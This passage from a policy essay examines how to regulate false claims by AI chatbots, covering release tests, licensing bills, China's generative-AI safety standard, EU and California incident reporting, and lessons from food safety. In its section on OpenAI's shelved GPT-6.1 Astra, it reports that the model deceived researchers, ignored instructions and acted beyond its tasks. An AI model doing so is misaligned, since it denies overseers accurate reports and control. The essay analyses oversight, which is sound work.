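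Wording also affects whether models fail. When a group of four versions of a question caused any failures among the 12 best models, usually only one version caused them. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused few errors. A release test for doses should therefore include both "two 500s at noon" and "1,000 mg at 12:00".

The settings can change the result as much as the choice of model does. GPT-6.2 Astra was right all 16 times on 92.4% of groups at its highest reasoning effort, but on 74.3% at low effort. More reasoning generally costs more to run, so a firm has a financial reason to take the test at high effort and then serve the public at low effort. The release test has to fix the settings and cover the product that people will use, including its instructions and document store. Kelly and colleagues tested models without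 a system prompt or tools.

None of these percentages measures the rate of false claims in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In groups of questions without images, the nine best models answered 83% to 97% of the questions correctly all 16 times. Hard questions are good for finding faults, but only a random sample of real questions can estimate how often users get false answers. That sample can go out of date once the public starts using the product, so regulators also need audits of answers in everyday use.

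In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, instead of accounting for the detail that had changed. This is worrying for questions about doses, because a chatbot that gives the general paracetamol limit to someone taking Tylenol Extra Strength makes much the same mistake.

### Leaked, rehearsed and disputed questions

Once test questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, even unintentionally. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Models rank in almost the same order on the public set as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97, so developers can check their progress without seeing the private questions. But Google holds those questions and also makes several of the models on the leaderboard.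 If the law requires models to pass a test before release, an organization that doesn't sell models should hold the private questions.

Even when the questions are secret, a developer may pass by trying repeatedly. Under the rule that allows 11 false claims in 1,000, a chatbot that makes false claims exactly 2% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions with that same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is nearly one in five, even with fresh questions every time. If the questions stay the same, the developer can also learn from each result which changes help. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report all of them, including private runs of the same kind of test.

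Writing new questions for each attempt takes a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 complete groups of questions. They dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people could solve the original question. They then dropped 115 of the remaining 251, nearly half, for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a version that changed the task. These questions were meant to be easy, so questions about drug interactions would presumably need even more checking.

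A benchmark can reasonably drop every question whose answer somebody disputes. So can a release test for the dose chatbot, because the drug label settles most questions. For a general assistant, the remaining test would cover only uncontroversial facts, although many of the false claims that worry lawmakers concern disputed ones. If the designers keep the disputed questions, they have to write an official answer key or decide which disagreements a model must report.

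### A company's own gate

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear recent case of a model failing its developer's own pre-release tests. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive the company's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

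The decision shows that a pre-release test can stop a commercially important product, since people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement at working without human help. It is weaker evidence that such tests can prevent false claims, because a test for deception can catch a model that lies about what it has done, but not a chatbot that approves a double dose by mistake. OpenAI also chose the tests, set the bar and judged the result. An outsider can't tell from the phrase "the bar" how much deception the company would have accepted, or whether it would have made the same choice if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

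### Who can say no

Some American lawmakers want the government to decide whether a model can be released. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing regime that would require approval before the most advanced models are released, and says this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. All three are still proposals.

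The MONITOR Act targets dangerous frontier models. It would probably not apply to a small firm's chatbot that advises on doses, although it might apply to the general model the chatbot is built on. The Act matters for false claims because, under a licence, a model stays off the market by default until an official approves it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a weaker design, in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. The institute points out that the effectiveness of this requirement would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

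A licence shifts the burden of a slow agency from the public to the developer. An understaffed agency working to a deadline lets untested models through, while one that issues licences delays good models along with bad ones, including updates that would correct known errors. For the dose chatbot, a sensible compromise might be to require approval only for the first release. The firm could then release later updates once they pass the same test, and the regulator would check a random selection. Requiring approval before release may also be an unlawful restraint on speech.

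### China's pass marks

China has already written numerical pass marks for generative AI into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The full text is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 types of risk and sets out the tests in detail:

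- **Training data.** The provider may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.
- **Answers.** The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. People grade the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software does the same. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks.
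- **Refusals.** The provider keeps two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

The rule on refusals prevents a model from passing by declining to answer, which a limit on bad answers alone would allow. However, the standard ignores sampling error, because it compares the measured rate directly with the pass mark. A model with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, but the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 88.0% to 91.7%. A model with 15 wrongful refusals out of 300 also passes, although its true rate of wrongful refusal could be as high as 8%.

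The provider writes the questions and the procedure for judging the answers, and it must test again after important updates. Government departments and outside evaluators can use the standard as a reference, including when providers file or register their services. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the standard as recommended, so it isn't binding by itself. But Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the requirements as a supporting document for China's 2023 Interim Measures, the regulations that directly govern these services. A provider that ignores the standard therefore still takes a risk.

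The list of risks makes this a content rule, although much of it is written as process regulation, with sampling plans, separate roles for data labellers and their reviewers, and records that an inspector can read. The first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and spreading "false and harmful information". A provider could follow every sampling and record-keeping rule and still fail because its model gave unacceptable answers about the government.

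The refusal test applies even to products that have nothing to do with politics. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The maker of a specialized model may leave out subjects the model doesn't cover, but must then add them to the questions the model should refuse. So the maker of a Chinese chatbot that advises on doses and has no material on history would have to show that the chatbot declines to discuss history. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* concludes that the country's standards reflect its leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

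The requirements for factual accuracy are much looser. A provider must take technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but testers check only that the company has a policy and that such measures exist. There is no maximum rate of false claims. The rule is stricter for medical information services, where an answer that is grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge or mainstream perception counts as one of the 31 risks. But a bank of 2,000 questions needs to include only 20 on that risk, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten. A chatbot that gives dosage advice could get all ten badly wrong, lose one percentage point and still reach the 90% needed to pass.

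## Reporting false claims as incidents

A chatbot can pass its release test and still tell many people the wrong drug dose. If it answers 100,000 questions a day and 1% of its answers contain a false claim, it gives about 1,000 wrong answers a day. Developers can fix only the errors they hear about, so the EU and California have passed laws that require reports of certain incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or could have caused a defined harm. Neither law covers most false claims, and even a much broader reporting requirement would reveal little about how often a model is wrong.

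### From a complaint to a new test question

Suppose a software firm builds the dose chatbot and a pharmacy chain offers it to customers. A man asks it how much paracetamol he can take, follows its answer of 4,000 mg a day, and ends up in hospital with liver damage. Assume for now that the incident rules in the EU's AI Act apply to this chatbot.

Somebody first has to connect the injury with the chatbot's answer. The software firm sees only that the conversation ended, and the hospital may never learn that a chatbot was involved. In this case the man's daughter complains to the pharmacy chain, which is the "deployer" under the Act and must immediately tell the software firm, the "provider". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's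 duties.

The provider then classifies the event. Under the draft guidance, an AI system caused a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Indirect causes count, such as a wrong scan analysis that misleads a doctor. A stay in hospital is serious enough to report. The provider doesn't have to report harm that results from a user's "wrong, unexpected use", but this chatbot is meant to answer questions about paracetamol.

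Once the provider thinks a link is reasonably likely, it must notify the authority immediately. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the text as amended in July 2026, also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries

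The first report can be incomplete. The authority has seven days from receiving it to take appropriate measures.

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause, even though it will want to fix the chatbot at once. The draft guidance's examples of such changes are software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. A careful firm would save a copy of everything before changing anything, but it can't save a licensed model that the supplier has already replaced.

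Suppose the log shows that the chatbot asked the man whether he had liver disease, and he said no because he knew his condition only as hepatitis. The firm rewrites the question to name common liver conditions and searches its logs for other people who might have made the same mistake. It should then add the misunderstanding to its hazard plan and similar patients to its release test, or the next version may repeat the error. Article 73 doesn't mention the plan or the test, although the Act's article on quality management requires a written procedure for reporting incidents.

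### What the two laws leave out

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

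Firms may well apply this definition differently. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a key problem with the scheme is that the threshold for seriousness is hard to assess uniformly.

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. Like the Act's rules on training data, it would probably cover the dose chatbot only if the chatbot is a medical device. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so a report of the man's injury would go to regulators under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. If the chatbot isn't a medical device, Article 73 probably doesn't require anyone to report the injury.

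The rules for high-risk systems are also delayed. They apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and to systems embedded in products from August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

Another article of the Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They might have to report an injury caused by a general assistant. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will also supervise systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. So the AI Office would supervise a high-risk system that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise one that a small firm built by licensing the same model.

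California's law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

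- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- developers lose control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

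SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If a frontier model mistakenly recommended fatal doses of paracetamol to 60 people, its developer would probably not have to report it.

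Only the last kind of event on California's list clearly includes false statements, and it covers statements to the developer, not the public. SB 53 also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The deception that reportedly kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market occurred in internal tests, so it might not have qualified as an incident.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose puts someone in hospital | Serious harm, but who must report it, and under which law, depends on the product | No report |
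| A user notices a wrong dose in time | No report, because no harm followed | No report |
| A chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime | Usually no report | No report |
| A chatbot repeats a small error to a million users | No report unless the provider learns of a serious harm | No report |

In the second case, the maker of a dose chatbot that counts as a medical device may have to report a near miss, because the Medical Device Regulation covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. The AI Act covers an incident only if that harm happened. A near miss reveals the same fault as an injury, so the firm can learn about it before anyone gets hurt.

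A false accusation could count as a breach of fundamental rights under the AI Act, since the EU's data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate. But the draft guidance would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. ChatGPT's false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered his sons concerned one family, so it would probably not be reportable unless the distress made someone seriously ill. Wolf River Electric's lost contracts probably wouldn't count as harm to property either, because the guidance focuses on damage that stops people from using the property.

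The fourth case is the hardest for any law that applies only after an identifiable injury. Suppose a general assistant tells a million people that the daily limit for Tylenol Extra Strength is 4,000 mg, when it is 3,000 mg. Most of them will never take that much. A few might be harmed, but neither they nor their doctors are likely to connect the harm with something the patient read weeks earlier. The draft guidance recognizes public health as a collective interest, but no one has to report a widespread infringement unless it is also a serious incident.

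### Why more reports can mean fewer errors

A regulator that receives 1,000 reports one year and 3,000 the next might conclude that a chatbot is getting worse. But the number of reports depends on four things:

reports = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*

The number of reports a firm receives is *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*, where *N* is the number of answers its chatbot gives, *p* is the share that are false, *d* is the share of false answers that users notice, and *r* is the share of noticed false answers that they report. Suppose the chatbot gives 10 million answers in its first year, 2% of them are false, users notice 5% of the false ones, and they report 10% of those they notice. The firm receives 1,000 reports. In the second year, the chatbot gives 30 million answers and only 1% are false. Users still notice 5% of the false ones, but a new "report this answer" button doubles the share they report to 20%.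 The firm now receives 3,000 reports, three times as many, although the chatbot is wrong half as often.

The number of reports can also fall without the chatbot becoming more accurate. If it starts linking to official-looking documents and users notice only 1% of its errors instead of 5%, reports fall from 1,000 in the first year to 200. A firm could also reduce reports by hiding the button. And because the legal deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, a firm that avoids looking for incidents has fewer to report.

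Medicine regulators have dealt with underreporting for decades, because they rely heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If between 2% and 18% of side effects are reported, 300 reports could represent anywhere from about 1,700 to 15,000 side effects.

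False claims are probably even harder to count than drug side effects. A patient with a rash at least knows that something is wrong, and the doctor can ask which drugs the patient takes. Someone who reads a wrong date or a misdescribed study usually won't notice the mistake unless they already know the answer.

### Checking a sample of ordinary answers

A firm can estimate both its false-claim rate and how many false claims go unreported by checking a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Suppose the dose chatbot gives 3 million answers a month, and pharmacists check 2,000 chosen at random, with identifying details removed. If 24 contain a false dose, the rate is 1.2%, give or take sampling and grading errors, or about 36,000 wrong answers a month. If the firm received 90 reports that month, roughly one error in 400 was reported.

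Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. An error that affects three of 3 million answers has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,000, and that chance is no higher if the error could kill someone. A firm needs reports to find such errors and samples to tell whether the chatbot is improving.

The best-known study of the quality of AI answers about news is by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were common, and 20% of the answers had significant problems with accuracy and 14% with missing context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30%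 to 37% for the other three.

Unlike a collection of complaints, the study has a known number of answers, but its 45% is not the error rate in everyday use. The broadcasters chose the 30 questions from ones their audiences had asked, and the rate depends heavily on the questions. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup matches, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The broadcasters also asked for answers that used their own reporting where possible, which most people don't do. They have a stake in the result because they want regulators to make their news more prominent in AI answers.

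Repeating such a study can reveal a trend. The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The comparison isn't exact, because the second round used the assistants' free versions, which the researchers describe as a change. It is still far better evidence of improvement than a fall in complaints would be.

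The broadcasters don't seem to have repeated the full study in the first half of 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The nearest recent equivalent is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Researchers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it.

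### Pilots, public databases and candour

A regulator also has to decide who may read the reports. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have confidentially reported mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. So pilots have a reason to report near misses that nobody else would discover, and other pilots can read about them. NASA warns users of the database that they can't tell from the reports how common a problem is.

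AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public database that compiles cases mainly from news stories and other public sources. It names the companies involved, so anyone can look up a company's record, and it doesn't need their cooperation. But it only includes cases that somebody has made public. A false murder accusation that a campaign group turns into a legal complaint is therefore more likely to be recorded than a wrong dose that a user notices in time.

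California has adopted aviation's confidentiality without the features that make it useful in aviation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. The public will get an annual summary of combined, anonymous figures, with the first due on January 1, 2027. Reporting an incident doesn't protect a developer from penalties, although a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what the reports will lead to.

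Developers have reasons to fear reporting false claims. A report of a false accusation, for example, could help a plaintiff prove that the company knew its model was making things up. But protecting a company that has hurt someone would go much further than protecting a pilot who admits a near miss. Removing names would also do much less to hide who filed a report, because only a handful of companies make the leading models.

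A sensible system would treat near misses as aviation does and injuries more openly. Developers would report near misses in confidence, and the regulator would publish the details without names. Courts would not accept the report as proof of fault, but plaintiffs could still demand the underlying logs. For serious injuries, the regulator would name the product and publish what went wrong, leaving out the patient's identity. Employees should also be able to report incidents, since a developer may prefer not to. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself, so an engineer worried about double doses would have to rely on other laws.

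### What a useful report would contain

California's reporting form must ask for four things: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An official who received those four facts about a wrong dose couldn't reproduce the error, find its cause or tell how many people it had affected. A useful report of a false claim would need at least these fields:

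1. **The exchange.** The exact question and answer, and anything earlier in the conversation that affected the answer, without identifying details.
2. **The claim and the evidence against it.** For a dose, this would be the product's label and its date.
3. **The system.** The product, model version, settings and standing instructions in use at the time.
4. **The sources.** Every passage that the software retrieved for the answer.
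5. **The outcome.** Whether the claim hurt someone, could have hurt someone, or had no known effect.
6. **The discovery.** Whether the firm learned of the error from a user, an employee, a random sample or a lawsuit.
7. **The scale.** How many other users received the same claim, and how many answers the firm searched to find out.
8. **The response.** The likely cause, the correction, and any change to the hazard plan or release test.

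The second field is for evidence rather than a verdict, so a regulator can record an error about paracetamol without ruling on what is true. This works less well for disputed claims, so mandatory reporting should start with the subjects the hazard plans cover, such as medicine doses.

A firm also couldn't file 1,000 of these reports a day, so it should file one for each distinct error and update the seventh field as it finds more cases. The firm would then file a single report on the wrong Tylenol limit, showing that a million people had received it, and the regulator wouldn't have to wait for one of them to be hospitalized.

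## Evidence from food, laboratories and credit ratings

No government has required hazard plans, release tests and error reports for AI claims for long enough to show whether these rules make models more accurate. The nearest evidence comes from industries where lawmakers tried process rules decades ago. The best data are on food, because health departments count some of the people who get ill from contaminated food. Medical laboratories and credit-rating agencies are closer to AI because they sell claims, but there is less evidence about whether regulation made those claims more accurate.

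### Did the juice rule work?

When the FDA required juice producers to write HACCP plans and cut dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, it forecast in a press release that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 illnesses a year (FDA, 2001). Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, later estimated that it had prevented between 462 and 508 a year, about a twelfth of the forecast.

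But the two figures may not measure the same thing. The FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), which sets out the rule and the reasoning behind it, started from nine outbreaks between 1992 and 2000 that made 783 people ill, or 87 a year. Most people with food poisoning never get a laboratory test, so the agency multiplied the reported cases for each microbe by a factor for under-reporting. It then subtracted 140 cases that warning labels were already expected to prevent, and estimated the share of the rest that the rule would prevent.

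| Microbe | Reported cases a year | Multiplier | Estimated cases a year | Cases the rule would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus cereus* | 9 | 380 | 3,420 | 340 |
| *Cryptosporidium parvum* | 3 | 1,071 | 3,210 | 3,200 |
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 160 |
| *Salmonella* | 64 | 38 | 2,430 | 2,340 |

(The FDA's own table gives 2 reported cases of *Bacillus cereus*, evidently a misprint, since its other figures require 9.) The last column adds up to 6,040. More than half of that comes from *Cryptosporidium*, for which the estimate is based entirely on a single 1996 outbreak that made 31 people ill. One commenter had objected to any multiplier above 100. If the FDA had agreed, its forecast would have been about 2,900. The agency acknowledged that nobody could check its estimates against the real number of illnesses, because nobody can observe it.

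Minor and Parrett used records of illnesses and outbreaks that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from 1998 to 2008. If their 462 to 508 illnesses are reported cases, they should be compared with the FDA's forecast before it applied the multipliers, which was fewer than 80 cases a year. The rule would then have done about six times better than expected. If they had already scaled the cases up for under-reporting, the rule achieved about a twelfth of the forecast that included the multipliers.

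Another count makes both readings look odd. In *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe (2008) found 1,366 reported illnesses from juice in 11 years, or about 124 a year, so a rule could hardly prevent 500 reported cases a year. Part of the explanation may be that Minor and Parrett counted "juice-bearing products", while Vojdani and colleagues left out lemonade, punch and other mixed drinks. Minor and Parrett also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in juice illnesses with the change in a group that the rule didn't affect. If illnesses in the comparison group rise, the estimated number of prevented cases can be larger than the drop in juice illnesses.

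The choice of years can also change whether the rule appears to have worked. Based on figures from Vojdani and colleagues, juice made about 48 people ill a year from 1995 to 1998, 210 a year from 1999 to 2001, and 136 a year from 2002 to 2005, while the rule was coming into force. The rule looks like a success compared with the three years just before it, but a failure compared with 1995 to 1998. One orange juice outbreak in 1999 accounts for much of the difference.

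A well-known study reported that restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the result disappeared with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway.

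A similar estimate for eggs is another reason to be careful with the juice estimate. *A retrospective review of the economic impact* (Minor and Parrett, 2016) applied the same method to an FDA rule on eggs and found 308 to 434 fewer illnesses a year, but its data ended in 2008 and the FDA didn't finalize the rule until 2009. Producers may have acted early because they expected the rule, but the method may also have picked up some other change.

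### Heat or paperwork

The individual outbreaks are more informative than the totals. Vojdani and colleagues describe six outbreaks from 2002 to 2005, in which 543 people fell ill. Of these, 216 drank cider that the rule didn't cover, nearly all of it from an orchard that sold directly to customers. Another 296 drank juice from two producers that broke the rule. One had treated its cider with ozone, which investigators judged too weak to make it safe. The other had a validated plan but didn't follow it. Ten of the remaining 31 people drank juice that had probably picked up a chemical in a classroom.

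So almost nobody in these outbreaks fell ill from juice that producers had treated as the rule required. This finding probably makes the rule look somewhat better than it was, because investigators search hardest for violations after an outbreak. Still, we would expect the same finding if the treatment works and the remaining danger comes from exemptions and non-compliance.

Heat treatment may explain more of the improvement than hazard planning does. In the early twentieth century, American cities ordered dairies to pasteurize milk but did not require a hazard analysis. Cities adopted these ordinances at different times, which makes their effect easier to separate from other changes. *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026) estimates that the ordinances cut deaths from milkborne disease by 16%, saving about 800 to 1,200 lives a year.

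Raw oysters are the opposite case, because producers must have a safety plan but don't heat the oysters. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, by a critic who took part in the FDA's discussions of the juice rule, argues that HACCP failed for raw seafood because producers had no step that could remove the contamination. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. The Mercatus Center generally favours less regulation, and a rise in illness doesn't prove that the plans did nothing. But the argument should be taken seriously for AI, which has no equivalent of pasteurization either.

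Planning also takes time. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Juice Safety Paperwork* (2026), the FDA estimates that the juice rule requires 461,426 hours of record-keeping a year, including the time spent on about 21 million monitoring records. That work may be worthwhile when the records show that a proven treatment happened, but it would be much harder to justify for a control that nobody has validated.

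### A ban for one bacterium and a plan for another

American meat regulation allows a rough comparison between judging a product and judging the process behind it. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 600 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died. The following year, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) adopted the food equivalent of an output rule by declaring raw ground beef containing this bacterium "adulterated", which made it illegal to sell knowingly.

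The department relied mainly on HACCP plans, backed by limits on the share of samples that could test positive for *Salmonella*. It didn't ban the bacterium, which is common on raw meat and which ordinary cooking kills. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, the department had at first also proposed requiring slaughterhouses to treat every carcass with an antimicrobial, chill meat within fixed times and test daily for *Salmonella*. The industry objected that fixed treatments and chilling times were "inconsistent with the HACCP philosophy", under which each plant chooses its own controls, and it also opposed the daily tests. The department dropped all three requirements, although it kept a test for harmless *E. coli* and did some *Salmonella* testing itself. AI companies can make the same argument against specific requirements they would rather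 not meet.

The ban seems to have gone better. The federal government had set targets of halving infections from four foodborne bacteria by 2010. *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* (Louis, Weller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country met the target for *E. coli* O157:H7 but missed the other three, and that *Salmonella* infections had risen.

Beef plants had to write HACCP plans as well, so the comparison is between a plan with a ban and a plan with a weaker limit, and it doesn't show that bans work and plans don't. Restaurants also changed how they cooked hamburgers, and the FDA issued new cooking temperatures for ground beef in 1993, before the ban. *Epidemiology of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreaks, United States, 1982–2002* credits investigations of fast-food outbreaks with major improvements in meat safety.

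The illness figures also include people who caught the bacteria from sources other than meat. *E. coli* O157:H7 also spreads through vegetables, water, live animals and children in daycare. Poultry causes only about a quarter of foodborne *Salmonella* illnesses, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help*, so even a perfect poultry rule wouldn't prevent most of them. Louis and colleagues partly attribute the rise before 2010 to large outbreaks from raw produce and peanut butter, which the meat rules didn't cover.

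Some evidence is more favorable to the plans. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* reports that Department of Agriculture economists estimated HACCP had cut foodborne illness in the US by 20% by 2003. The CDC also partly attributed a decline in several infections between 1996 and 2001 to the meat rule. But egg producers, farmers and the seafood industry were changing their practices in the same years, and the Consumer Federation of America found little progress afterwards.

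More recent trends are hard to interpret. *Salmonella* infections show no detectable change this decade, while infections from the wider group of *E. coli* that includes O157:H7 have increased. Laboratories have also adopted faster tests that find infections they used to miss, so some of the increase may reflect better detection. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if it introduced a hazard-plan rule and a "report this answer" button in the same year.

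### Whose contamination is it?

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company, bought beef trimmings and ground them. It adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998, and that autumn FSIS began testing its ground beef for *Salmonella*. FSIS took one sample a day for 53 days and allowed up to five positives. It had based this limit on the national average rate of positives in ground beef, 7.5%, so the limit reflected what the industry was already achieving rather than what would protect people's health.

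In the first round, 47% of Supreme Beef's samples tested positive. In the second, 11 of 53 (20.8%) did, although the company's own tests on parallel samples found only four positives. When the company was about to fail a third round, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued. Withdrawal would have shut the plant down, because a plant can't sell meat without inspection.

The company argued that the *Salmonella* was already in the trimmings when they arrived. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas quoted a hearing at which a government witness agreed that the most sanitary plant in the world could fail the test and that the department would then treat it as insanitary. The government also accepted that grinders cannot remove *Salmonella* from meat. The department's inspectors had already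 passed the meat at the slaughterhouse.

In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Fifth Circuit agreed with the company. The statute covered meat that a plant had "prepared, packed or held under insanitary conditions" so that it "may have been rendered injurious to health". The court read "rendered" to mean that something must go wrong inside the plant. It held the limit invalid because the limit regulated what the plant bought. The limit also couldn't show whether grinding had spread the contamination, because FSIS tested the meat only as it left the plant.

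A firm that licenses a general model and uses it to build a chatbot that recommends doses is in much the same position as Supreme Beef. If 4% of the doses are wrong, the firm can say the errors came with the model, and the developer can say the model passed its own tests and was never meant for dosing. Both may be telling the truth, in which case nobody is responsible for the errors.

The ruling suggests some ways around this. The judges didn't object to an older rule that made fish smokers heat their fish enough to control botulism, even though the bacteria might have been in the fish when it arrived. A legislature worried about the same argument could likewise require the chatbot firm to check every draft answer, whatever model it uses. The regulator could also test the licensed model and the finished chatbot on the same questions, because testing the chatbot alone can't show whether the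 firm reduced the model's errors or added to them. Suppose two chatbots each get 3% of doses wrong, but one firm started from a model that got 6% wrong and the other from a model that got 2% wrong. The first firm's controls halved the errors, while the second firm added some.

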